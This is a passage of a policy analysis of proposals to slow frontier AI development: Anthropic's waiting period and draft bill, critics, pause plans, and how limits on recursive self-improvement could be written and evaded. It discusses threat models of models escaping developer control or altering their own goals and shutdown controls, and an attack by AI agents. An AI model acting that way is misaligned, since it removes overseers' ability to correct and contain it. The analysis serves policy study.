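The last principle comes closest to a prohibition. If the agency set a threshold just below superintelligence and safety research never caught up, nobody could legally build a superintelligence. On Stuart Russell's reading of the Statement on Superintelligence, the main difference would be that an agency, rather than scientists and the public, decides when it is safe to go ahead. But the agency could check a limit on computation in January, before the model existed, while it could not check a capability threshold then.

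Amodei would let states pass stricter rules than the law's in most areas, and a company that complied with the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. He also wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access to data centres from China. These controls are part of the argument for slowing down. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a single 90-day wait could equal half the lead.

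### What Anthropic says it has done

Anthropic says it has begun to follow the principles voluntarily, though Amodei describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to give itself time to improve security and alignment. It may extend the delay, although smaller research projects continue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company has also held back the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

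After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will use it only for safety work for 14 days. Amodei admits that this is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require. The company says it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

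Outsiders also have little way to tell whether Anthropic chose the delay or, as one critic quoted by Freedom Bunker alleges, missed its schedule. The company's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October and described it as a step to prevent theft of the model's weights. The disclosure shows that Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay, but it leaves unclear how much of the delay was voluntary.

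### The October bill

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its terms differ considerably from those of the essay that Amodei published six weeks later:

| | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Unacceptable risk, or capability beyond a threshold without matching safety |
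| Who may block it | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through an administrative process |
| Who tests it | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies, or organizations that they license |
| State laws | Overrides those on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Sets a minimum that states could exceed in most areas |

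The draft also required the risk to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud. For the dangers that worry Amodei, the requirement that the risk be "imminent" might be a bigger obstacle than the billion-dollar threshold. He thinks a hostile swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but he put that danger six to 12 months away, which a judge might not consider imminent.

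Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let developers pay evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but they would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

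Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Bullock calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had proposed. But Bullock thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. The draft gave regulators almost no power to write further rules, and less power than the Act did to shut down a model in an emergency. Bullock acknowledged that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit those powers, since a president could abuse them against a company he disliked.

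Anthropic has reason to worry about that. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But the suspension also supports the critics, because it shows that the government can already stop a model without meeting the draft's conditions. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

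Diario TI reports that Bullock has since made the harsher charge on X that Anthropic is lobbying for minimal oversight, whatever its essays propose.

Anthropic gave its fullest answer in October, before the second essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put proposals from June into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. Anthropic was still working out whether the ideas in Amodei's September essay could become law.

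He promised to rewrite the section on state laws and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the damage threshold, which came from California law. He defended the courts' role in guarding against abuse, but said the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the bill would leave the government's other national security powers in place, which seems to conflict with reports that the draft barred every other agency from suspending a model.

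Cimino's answer explains why the draft lacked the newest ideas, but not why it was weaker than a bill already before Congress. Anthropic's position on state laws has at least been conditional for some time. Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, when there was no federal plan to replace it, as Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reported. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority unless there was a *strong* federal law. Its critics deny that the October draft met that standard. Bullock's charge will be much weaker if Anthropic now gives Congress a bill that matches the second essay, but he will have been right if the essay's stronger terms never appear in a bill.

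### The case against any binding rules

Some people think Amodei's proposals go too far. President Trump argues that strict regulation could let China catch up, and he calls fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accepts that losing control of a superintelligence is a legitimate worry, but thinks companies have exaggerated it beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling mandatory approval before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He points out that drug and aircraft regulators take years to approve new products. Even a one-year approval process would use up the whole American lead, by Amodei's own estimate.

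This is a good argument against slow approval, but it barely applies to a duty to report incidents or a waiting period of a length fixed by law. On China, Amodei argues that export controls would preserve enough of a lead for American companies to be careful. The suspension in June also shows that the government can interfere even without an AI law. Mowshowitz argues that the improvised suspension damaged relations with allies and made American technology look unreliable. He would prefer a formal power to halt a model at once, with the company able to challenge the halt quickly in court.

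The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the premise behind both a prohibition and emergency brakes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They expect the economic and social effects to take decades, because inventing methods, building useful applications and getting people to adopt them each take time. They consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent, and expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

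"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience and research to reduce uncertainty. It warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, since its main harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. Rules that left a few approved companies in charge of the best models could worsen inequality. But the argument applies less to some limited rules, such as incident reporting, which would reduce uncertainty.

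The argument is weak for AI research itself, where adoption is not slow. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems. Useful applications of better models may still spread slowly through the rest of the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, but the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents did not depend on anyone adopting them.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, respond to the same uncertainty differently. They want the United States to prepare now to slow automated AI research, using measures that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown. This is a reasonable compromise for people who can't settle whether AI is a normal technology, but it makes a clearer case for building the means to slow down than for a mandatory wait today.

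Critics also object that the rules would protect the companies that proposed them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that rules designed around companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He adds that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could shut it down. Hot Air claims that the outside evaluators would come from a safety movement funded by Anthropic and its associates. That isn't certain, but the possibility is a reason to want independent licensing, which the October draft lacked.

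According to *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, Sacks says Anthropic is lobbying for a law that would cover models trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. Under such a law, a startup that adapted an open model of that size might have to meet every requirement.

Anthropic's June proposal had a second test that would exempt such a startup. It covered only developers that also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A company of that size can afford to comply, but a startup that grew that large would still lose its exemption just as it became a serious rival.

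The waiting period might even favour competitors, because it would hold back a company with a much more capable model while others caught up. OhmyNews calls the timing of Amodei's second essay suspicious because it appeared as Google was gaining on Anthropic. That timing would make commercial sense only if Anthropic expected to fall behind.

Sacks thinks the rules Anthropic is lobbying for would burden too many companies, and Bullock thinks they would burden Anthropic too little. They could both be right. A law that covered small models but allowed intervention only in extreme cases would give startups a lot of paperwork and still leave the most dangerous models hard to stop. Congress could avoid both problems by covering only the largest developers and making it easier to block their models.

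## The case for limited rules as a temporary step towards a prohibition

Some people who want a prohibition would still accept limited rules first. They agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that limited rules can't contain the danger permanently. But they expect an international ban to take a long time to negotiate, and they don't want AI companies to operate without any rules until then.

### The AI Futures Project's sequence

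Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, sets out a plan of this kind for the AI Futures Project, the research group of the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo:

1. The United States passes a law to slow the use of AI in AI research. It could bar companies from using any model less than six months old for that research, bar every model made after January 2026, or cap the computing power they spend on it.
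2. American AI companies make themselves secure against attacks by foreign governments.
3. The companies work on alignment and safety in ways that add little to capabilities, and researchers develop a science of risk assessment.
4. Governments try to agree on an international ban, to last until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely.
5. If the ban doesn't work out, the United States sabotages China's AI development to gain a longer lead, and spends the extra time on safety.

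Under the six-month version of the law, a company that finished training a model at the end of March could not use it to help build the next one until the end of September. Amodei's waiting period would end by the end of June at the latest.

For the fourth step, Westover cites MIRI's proposed agreement. The AI Futures Project and MIRI therefore want much the same ban, although the treaty drafters object to smaller steps. Westover also mentions an alternative, Plan A, which Semafor describes as a temporary pause in frontier research by the United States and China while the industry prepares to develop AI safely.

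### Why slow down now

Westover argues that slowing down now would make it easier for companies and countries to coordinate later. A company's promise to stop once AI becomes dangerous is hard to believe, but giving up progress today shows that the company is serious. A promise to stop later also sets no date, so diplomats might have only a few weeks to negotiate an agreement if developers suddenly decided that their next model was too dangerous to build.

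The companies' own promises give this argument some support. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. That exception would apply in a close race, which is when a promise to stop matters most. Amodei's promise to stop has no such exception, but outsiders can't check whether he still believes Anthropic can build AI safely.

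The risk of theft is another reason to stop early. A company that stops just before building a dangerous model already knows most of how to build it, and Westover worries that a foreign government could steal that knowledge and build the model itself. Westover concedes that slightly better models might help companies secure their systems, so it might be best to continue until models can do that and then pause.

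A costly signal helps only if the other side might respond to it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, thinks it might. His paper *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) rejects the common view that the AI race must be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. He imagines a country that puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival races, the country has good reason to race too. But if the rival goes slowly, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so the country has good reason to go slowly as well. Each country's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt.

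In a stag hunt, a visible slowdown could persuade a worried rival to slow down as well. Carlsmith acknowledges that it wouldn't persuade a rival that didn't believe in the danger. Americans doubt that China would slow down, but Chinese leaders also have little reason to expect American restraint while Trump encourages superintelligence. Anthropic's six-week delay probably won't change their minds, but a law that slowed every American developer might.

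*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the government decide now what level of automated AI research would be dangerous, and slow companies down only if they pass it. The government would then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Until then, it would invest in preparations such as technology for verifying international agreements. This is also a promise to slow down later, but a threshold published by a government is easier to believe than a company's assurance.

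Westover thinks the attack on Hugging Face and security failures at AI companies already show that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. If Westover is wrong, the country loses some months of progress, but if Fist and colleagues are wrong, the government may not discover that it set the threshold too high until a company has built something dangerous.

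### The appeals of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, published an open letter on AI. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports that he asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, as a precaution, until researchers find out how to make it safe. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) quotes him calling voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted states to require independent verification of what AI agents can do, and to set up a body that could investigate serious incidents at once. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that a week before the letter, he had called for international "red lines", limits that nobody may cross.

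A group of 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, issued a milder appeal on 21 September. Their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks the members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

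The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders did not openly suggest slowing down. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that their appeal is not binding and leaves the thresholds undefined. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Asking companies for *mandatory* testing is also a little strange, since a company can always drop a requirement it imposed on itself.

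The Future of Life Institute replied a week later in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). Brakel, the institute's global director of policy, welcomes the leaders' proposals as first steps but wants more. Citing Türk, he says countries should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, while also investing in hardware that can verify how people are using AI chips, so that the United States and China could make a deal later. He also insists that governments must not shield AI companies from liability.

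Brakel's reply doesn't mention a prohibition, although the same institute had launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for one, 11 months earlier. The institute seems to regard pressure on companies as compatible with a prohibition, though a sceptic might conclude that it has lowered its demands. Governments can put pressure on a handful of companies now, but a prohibition that bound China would need the verification technology first.

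It also signed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), in which civil-society groups ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. The signatories object that AI companies set their own limits and judge their own compliance. They want governments to replace those limits with a common threshold that independent experts can verify, and to give an authority the power to enforce safety requirements, even for models that a company uses only internally.

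### What restraint buys and what it costs

Restraint gives safety researchers more time. Carlsmith argues that they need enough time at each stage of AI development to make the next stage safe, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Restraint also delays the benefits of a safe superintelligence, and some people will die before those benefits arrive.

Carlsmith compares the two with a rough calculation. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. If a safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, a year's delay benefits the average person alive today if it makes superintelligence at least 0.75 percentage points less likely to end in disaster, and benefits civilization as a whole if it lowers that risk by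 at least 0.1 points. If a year of safety research cut the risk from 20% to 18%, the delay would easily meet both thresholds. If it cut the risk only to 19.5%, the delay would be good for civilization but bad for the average person alive today.

Carlsmith discusses an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today and uses an annual death rate of 2.5%. Bostrom concludes that a delay of a few years might be worthwhile but a decade or more would not. Carlsmith thinks that rate is too high and gives more weight to future generations, so he would accept a longer delay. But he expects the first few years to be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest safety discoveries first.

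This creates a problem for a prohibition that ends only when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. Carlsmith objects to conditions such as a formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus, because the world would remain exposed to other dangers while it waited. The "broad" consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for might be easier to reach.

### Partial and full restraint

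The most limited form of restraint is for a single company to slow down while it is ahead. The company needs nobody's agreement to do this, but it gains only as much time as its lead allows. If it keeps waiting after its rivals catch up, they create the same risks without it.

A national law covers every company in the country. Carlsmith is more optimistic about such a law than about a treaty, partly because a national regulator can approve new models as well as stop them. A company can show the regulator its secret methods without revealing them to competitors, and the regulator doesn't have to build any AI itself, just as the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building them. But a national law doesn't bind foreign companies.

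An international agreement could bind them, but it would be harder to run. If the United States wanted permission to develop a stronger model, an international agency might have to examine how the model worked. American officials would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass what they learned to Beijing. A treaty that stopped everyone from developing stronger models would avoid this problem, but countries would still need a way to decide when development could resume. Carlsmith also worries that a body strong enough to restrain both great powers could abuse its power.

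Even a worldwide ban might last only a few years. Inspectors can find large data centres much more easily than they can find a secret team working on better methods. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused, a rogue project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow under a ban, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or speed up if AI systems did more of the research.

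If Carlsmith is right, the prohibition would also be a stopgap, though a longer one, so the fact that a national law can't last forever is not much of an objection to passing one. Whether researchers use the time well matters more, which is why Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who would give up technical safety research to campaign for a ban. He doesn't share their goal either, since he thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

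### How long a stopgap could last

The American law in the AI Futures sequence would have to last until an international ban replaced it, and China could catch up before then. If American developers slowed to half their current pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, the American lead would shrink by half a month every month. A seven-month lead, the top of ChinaTalk's range, would last 14 months.

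This is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers would also slow down if they had fewer American advances to learn from. ChinaTalk also points out that each improvement in AI takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power falls behind less than one might expect. The analysis concludes that restrictions on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

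Even so, diplomats might have only a year or two, and they have moved slowly so far. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Three months before that deadline, AI Safety Connect was still asking governments to open negotiations.

The stopgap could arrive late. A commenter on a post by the AI Futures Project objects that American agencies routinely take 12 to 24 months to write a rule, and that a single judge could then suspend it. Congress could avoid much of this delay by setting the length of the waiting period in the law, but it would still have to pass the law over Trump's opposition.

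A temporary rule can also do harm when it ends. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that the organizers of a debate later that year couldn't find anyone to defend a simple pause, though many participants had signed the letter. Critics expected chips to keep improving during the pause, so that companies would make a sudden jump afterwards, with less time to find and fix faults than gradual progress would allow.

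This objection applies more strongly to a ban on using any model made after January 2026 than to a six-month wait for each new model. If Congress lifted the ban after two years, companies could start using two years' worth of better models for AI research on the same day, whereas the six-month waits would end at different times for different models.

### What would trigger the next step

Westover's sequence has no dates or thresholds for moving from one step to the next. In its earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project recommends moving from national to international pacing "if feasible, the earlier the better". Governments would therefore move when it was politically possible, without waiting for a model to do something alarming. That fits Westover's argument against stopping only when danger is near, but it doesn't oblige any government to move at a particular time. The heads of state would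 at least have a reason to meet when AI crossed a threshold, if anyone defined one, but they haven't committed to doing anything at the meeting.

The move from a failed ban to sabotage is more dangerous. A president who expected the talks to fail might start the sabotage early and so cause them to fail. Chinese leaders who knew about the plan might be more willing to sign an agreement, but they might also hide their data centres, which would make any agreement harder to verify. Carlsmith thinks the threat of sabotage may have some role in restraining AI, but he considers a system that relies on it dangerously unstable, partly because countries might learn to defend themselves. He also warns that attacks on AI projects could lead to war between great powers.

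### A temporary rule that becomes permanent

Türk and the groups behind the civil-society statement would end their limit once research has made self-improvement safe. It isn't clear who would decide that. AI companies would have the most to gain from saying the condition had been met, which is a good reason to leave the decision to an independent authority like the one the groups propose. But meeting the condition would let developers resume, not lead to a prohibition, and if it were never met, the limit would stay in force.

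Supporters of a prohibition might not mind a strict limit that became permanent, but they have more to fear from a weak rule that legislators never revisit. Westover opposes starting with a rule that lets companies continue whenever auditors accept their safety arguments, because it could give dangerous projects official approval. Brakel's objection to a liability shield makes sense for a similar reason. Congress could lengthen a waiting period later, but companies would fight hard to keep the shield once they had it.

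One possible remedy is an expiry date. Carlsmith suggests expiry dates to stop the institutions that enforce restraint from becoming entrenched. An expiry date would also force legislators to vote again on what should come next. But if they couldn't agree in time, the limit would lapse and the race would resume. They could avoid this by writing the law so that the limit became stricter on that date unless they voted to relax it. AI companies would then have a reason to support negotiations for something better, but also a reason to oppose passing the law.

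## How a limit on AI systems building their successors could be written and enforced

Amodei's waiting period, the AI Futures Project's plan and the civil-society statement on recursive self-improvement all depend on a law that somebody still has to draft. AI already does much of the work that law would limit. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude writes most of the company's code, and the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. One employee quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* had not personally written any code for five months.

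A law that banned all AI assistance would force these engineers to go back to writing code by hand. A ban on full automation alone would change nothing today, because no AI system can yet build its successor without people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei thinks AI may be able to do this in the near future. A limit that affects research before then has to fall between these two bans.

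Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) divides AI's role in AI research into three stages. In the first, people design the experiments, write the code and judge the results with AI's help. In the second, AI does most of that work under human supervision, and in the third it works with nobody involved. Parekh thinks the industry has reached the second stage. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told the evaluators at METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous work. That sounds closer to the first stage. If Congress allowed AI to "assist" but not to "do most of the work", people would disagree about whether Anthropic was already breaking the law.

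### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings.

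Congress could cap AI's share of the research at, say, 30%, but that share would be hard to measure because some parts of a research project matter more than others. If Claude ran 99 routine experiments and a person had the one idea that made them worth running, Claude would have done 99% of the tasks but perhaps less than half of the work that mattered.

OpenAI describes the kinds of work its AI does rather than the share. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated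 AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". Today's models arguably do that already, so a legislature would need a much more exact definition.

Both companies grade themselves. They may be tempted to exaggerate now, because investors like to hear that research is speeding up. If a high score triggered a legal limit, they would have a reason to understate their scores.

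The best outside estimate is METR's. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and measured how fast the company's models were improving, not how much of the work AI did. The results are hard to reconcile with the company's other figures:

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote | Over 80% of merged code | Anthropic |
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 average | Anthropic |
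| Research that Claude "leads" | 26% | Anthropic, using its own models |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Informal polls of employees |
| Speed at which models improve | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data |

Writing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily produce eight times as much progress, since experiments still take time and computing power. Infobae reports that METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, the models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, instead of 1.9 times.

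METR's figure would also be hard to use as a legal threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It falls to 1.4 if one includes every developer's models. If the law had set a limit of 1.5, Anthropic's lawyers and the regulator could each have found a respectable analysis that supported their side. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check which analysis is best.

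Any such measure would have to include unreleased models. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7, and METR later got a higher number, partly because it had data on models Anthropic had not released. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Even a threshold a company wrote for itself can be hard to apply. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. When METR's report came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions but said only that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly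 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

For these reasons, it would be easier to write a law around something simpler than the degree of automation, such as a model's age or the amount of computing power a company uses.

### A ban on full automation

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced in September 2026 that he would introduce the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves. It would also ban models that, without human involvement, alter their own basic goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Once federal safeguards were in place, a new agency could approve these activities, so the bill is closer to a strict licensing rule than to a permanent prohibition.

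Khanna shared a summary with CNBC, but he doesn't appear to have published the text or introduced the bill since. If he introduced it now, it would lapse when this Congress ends in January. Without the text, the scope of "recursively" is unclear. If the ban applied only to a model that builds its successor without people, no company would have to change anything yet. If it applied to any model that contributes to a better one, Anthropic would have to stop using Claude to write most of its code. Common Dreams describes the target as AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input, which suggests the narrower reading.

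Under that reading, an inspector would have to determine whether people were really making the decisions. Suppose an AI system designed 500 experiments a day and an employee approved each one. In an eight-hour day, the employee would have less than a minute for each. A company could satisfy the wording of the law this way while automating nearly everything. One remedy would be to require a named employee to be able to explain every major change to a new model. Inspectors could then interview that employee, although they would need to know a lot about AI research to recognize a bad explanation.

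Khanna's bill would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, and they would report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled logging, safeguards or shutdown mechanisms would face criminal penalties. The logging provision could be especially useful, since inspectors need to know what a model was doing before they arrived. Stan's account mentions no exemption for safety research, though the agency could presumably approve some.

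Abdul El-Sayed, as the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a similar ban on recursive self-improvement and a cabinet-level agency to inspect AI laboratories, according to Common Dreams. In December, Khanna called for a global pause on self-improvement with "robust verification" that China was complying, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. He acknowledged that a comprehensive treaty wouldn't happen soon with Trump in office. A national ban faces a similar political obstacle, since House Speaker Mike Johnson hopes any rules will be voluntary, according to Common Dreams.

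Sanders and Casar's bill would partly avoid the drafting problem. During its pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the computing threshold, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An inspector wouldn't need to know whether a person or an AI system had designed a forbidden training run. Inspectors would need to know this under a self-improvement limit, because companies could still build better models.

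### A waiting period

A waiting period is defined by time rather than by human involvement. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only if a new model was significantly more capable than earlier ones. During the wait, the company could still use older models for capability research and the new one for safety work. For now, Anthropic decides for itself which models trigger its voluntary 14-day wait. A law would have to give that decision to an agency, which could have embedded evaluators check how the company used the new model.

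The most obvious way to evade the rule is to dispute when training ended. Developers usually train a model in stages and save unfinished versions along the way. If the 90-day wait began only after the last stage, a company could use an unfinished version for research while it completed the model. If the wait began earlier, part of it would pass before there was a finished model to study. The law could address both problems by banning research use from the start of training until 90 days after it ends.

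A company could also improve a model in many small steps, none of them significant alone. If the agency compared each new version with the one before, it might never impose a wait. It should instead compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up.

The rule should also bind anyone who uses a new model for frontier research, not just the company that trained it. Otherwise, two developers could release models on the same day and each use the other's without waiting.

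A waiting period alone can't "prevent full recursive self-improvement", which is the purpose Amodei gives for his speed limits. Once a 90-day wait ended, the company could legally let the model run the entire research programme with nobody involved. Preventing that would take a ban on full automation as well, or an agency that kept extending the wait.

### A six-month lag or a fixed cut-off date

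The six-month lag that Westover suggests would apply to every new model, whether or not it is significantly more capable. An inspector would therefore need to know only when the company made the model and what the company used it for.

A company might respond by calling a new model an update. For example, it could train its January model much further in June and argue that it was still the January model. The law could treat any further training as creating a new model, but then even a small correction would restart the waiting period. That would discourage companies from fixing safety faults in the models their researchers used. An exception for small corrections would solve this, but someone would have to decide what counted as small.

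Westover's alternative is to ban the use of any model made after January 2026 in AI research. A regulator could publish a list of permitted models with a digital fingerprint of each, and inspectors could check the models in use against it. This rule would probably be the easiest of the five to check. It would also become stricter over time, because the permitted models would fall further behind the newest ones.

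The date falls at roughly the time when, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research. The limit probably wouldn't bring Claude's share all the way back to that level, because engineers have since learned to use AI systems better and could write new software that helped the old models work together. A company might also pass research tasks to an outside contractor that used newer models, unless the law covered work done on the company's behalf.

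Westover doesn't specify an exemption from either rule for safety work. He wants companies to continue alignment research in ways that don't improve capabilities too much, but researchers who had to use old models would presumably make slower progress.

### A cap on computing power for AI research

Westover's last option is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, either to zero or to 10% of what they use at the end of 2026. The cap would apply to both human and AI researchers. Under the 10% cap, a company that ran 1,000 experiments a month could run only 100 of the same size. AI agents also need computing power to think and write code, so the company would have to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

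This design avoids the question of how much of the research is done by AI, but an inspector would have to distinguish research from a company's other uses of its chips. A company might use the same data centre to answer customers' questions in the morning and test a new training method at night. Power measurements would show that the chips were busy, but not necessarily why. The inspector would also need the company's job records and some way to check that they were accurate.

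A company could evade the cap by disguising experiments as customer service, perhaps by testing new methods on a product with millions of users. It could also rent chips through another company. And it could legally look for research methods that need less computing power, so the regulator might have to lower the cap over time.

A cap of zero would be close to a full pause on research, and it would stop safety experiments too unless the law exempted them. Under a 10% cap, a company could choose to use its whole allowance for safety, but competition would push it to use most of it for capabilities. A separate allowance for safety would remove that incentive, but it would give companies a reason to classify as much work as possible as safety research.

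### The exemption for safety work

Exempting safety work from these rules is sensible because slowing down is meant to give safety research time to catch up. AI systems might help a lot with that research. Fist and Khan describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar amount of time. Anthropic's models also found many of the 18,000 security problems that the company says it has fixed.

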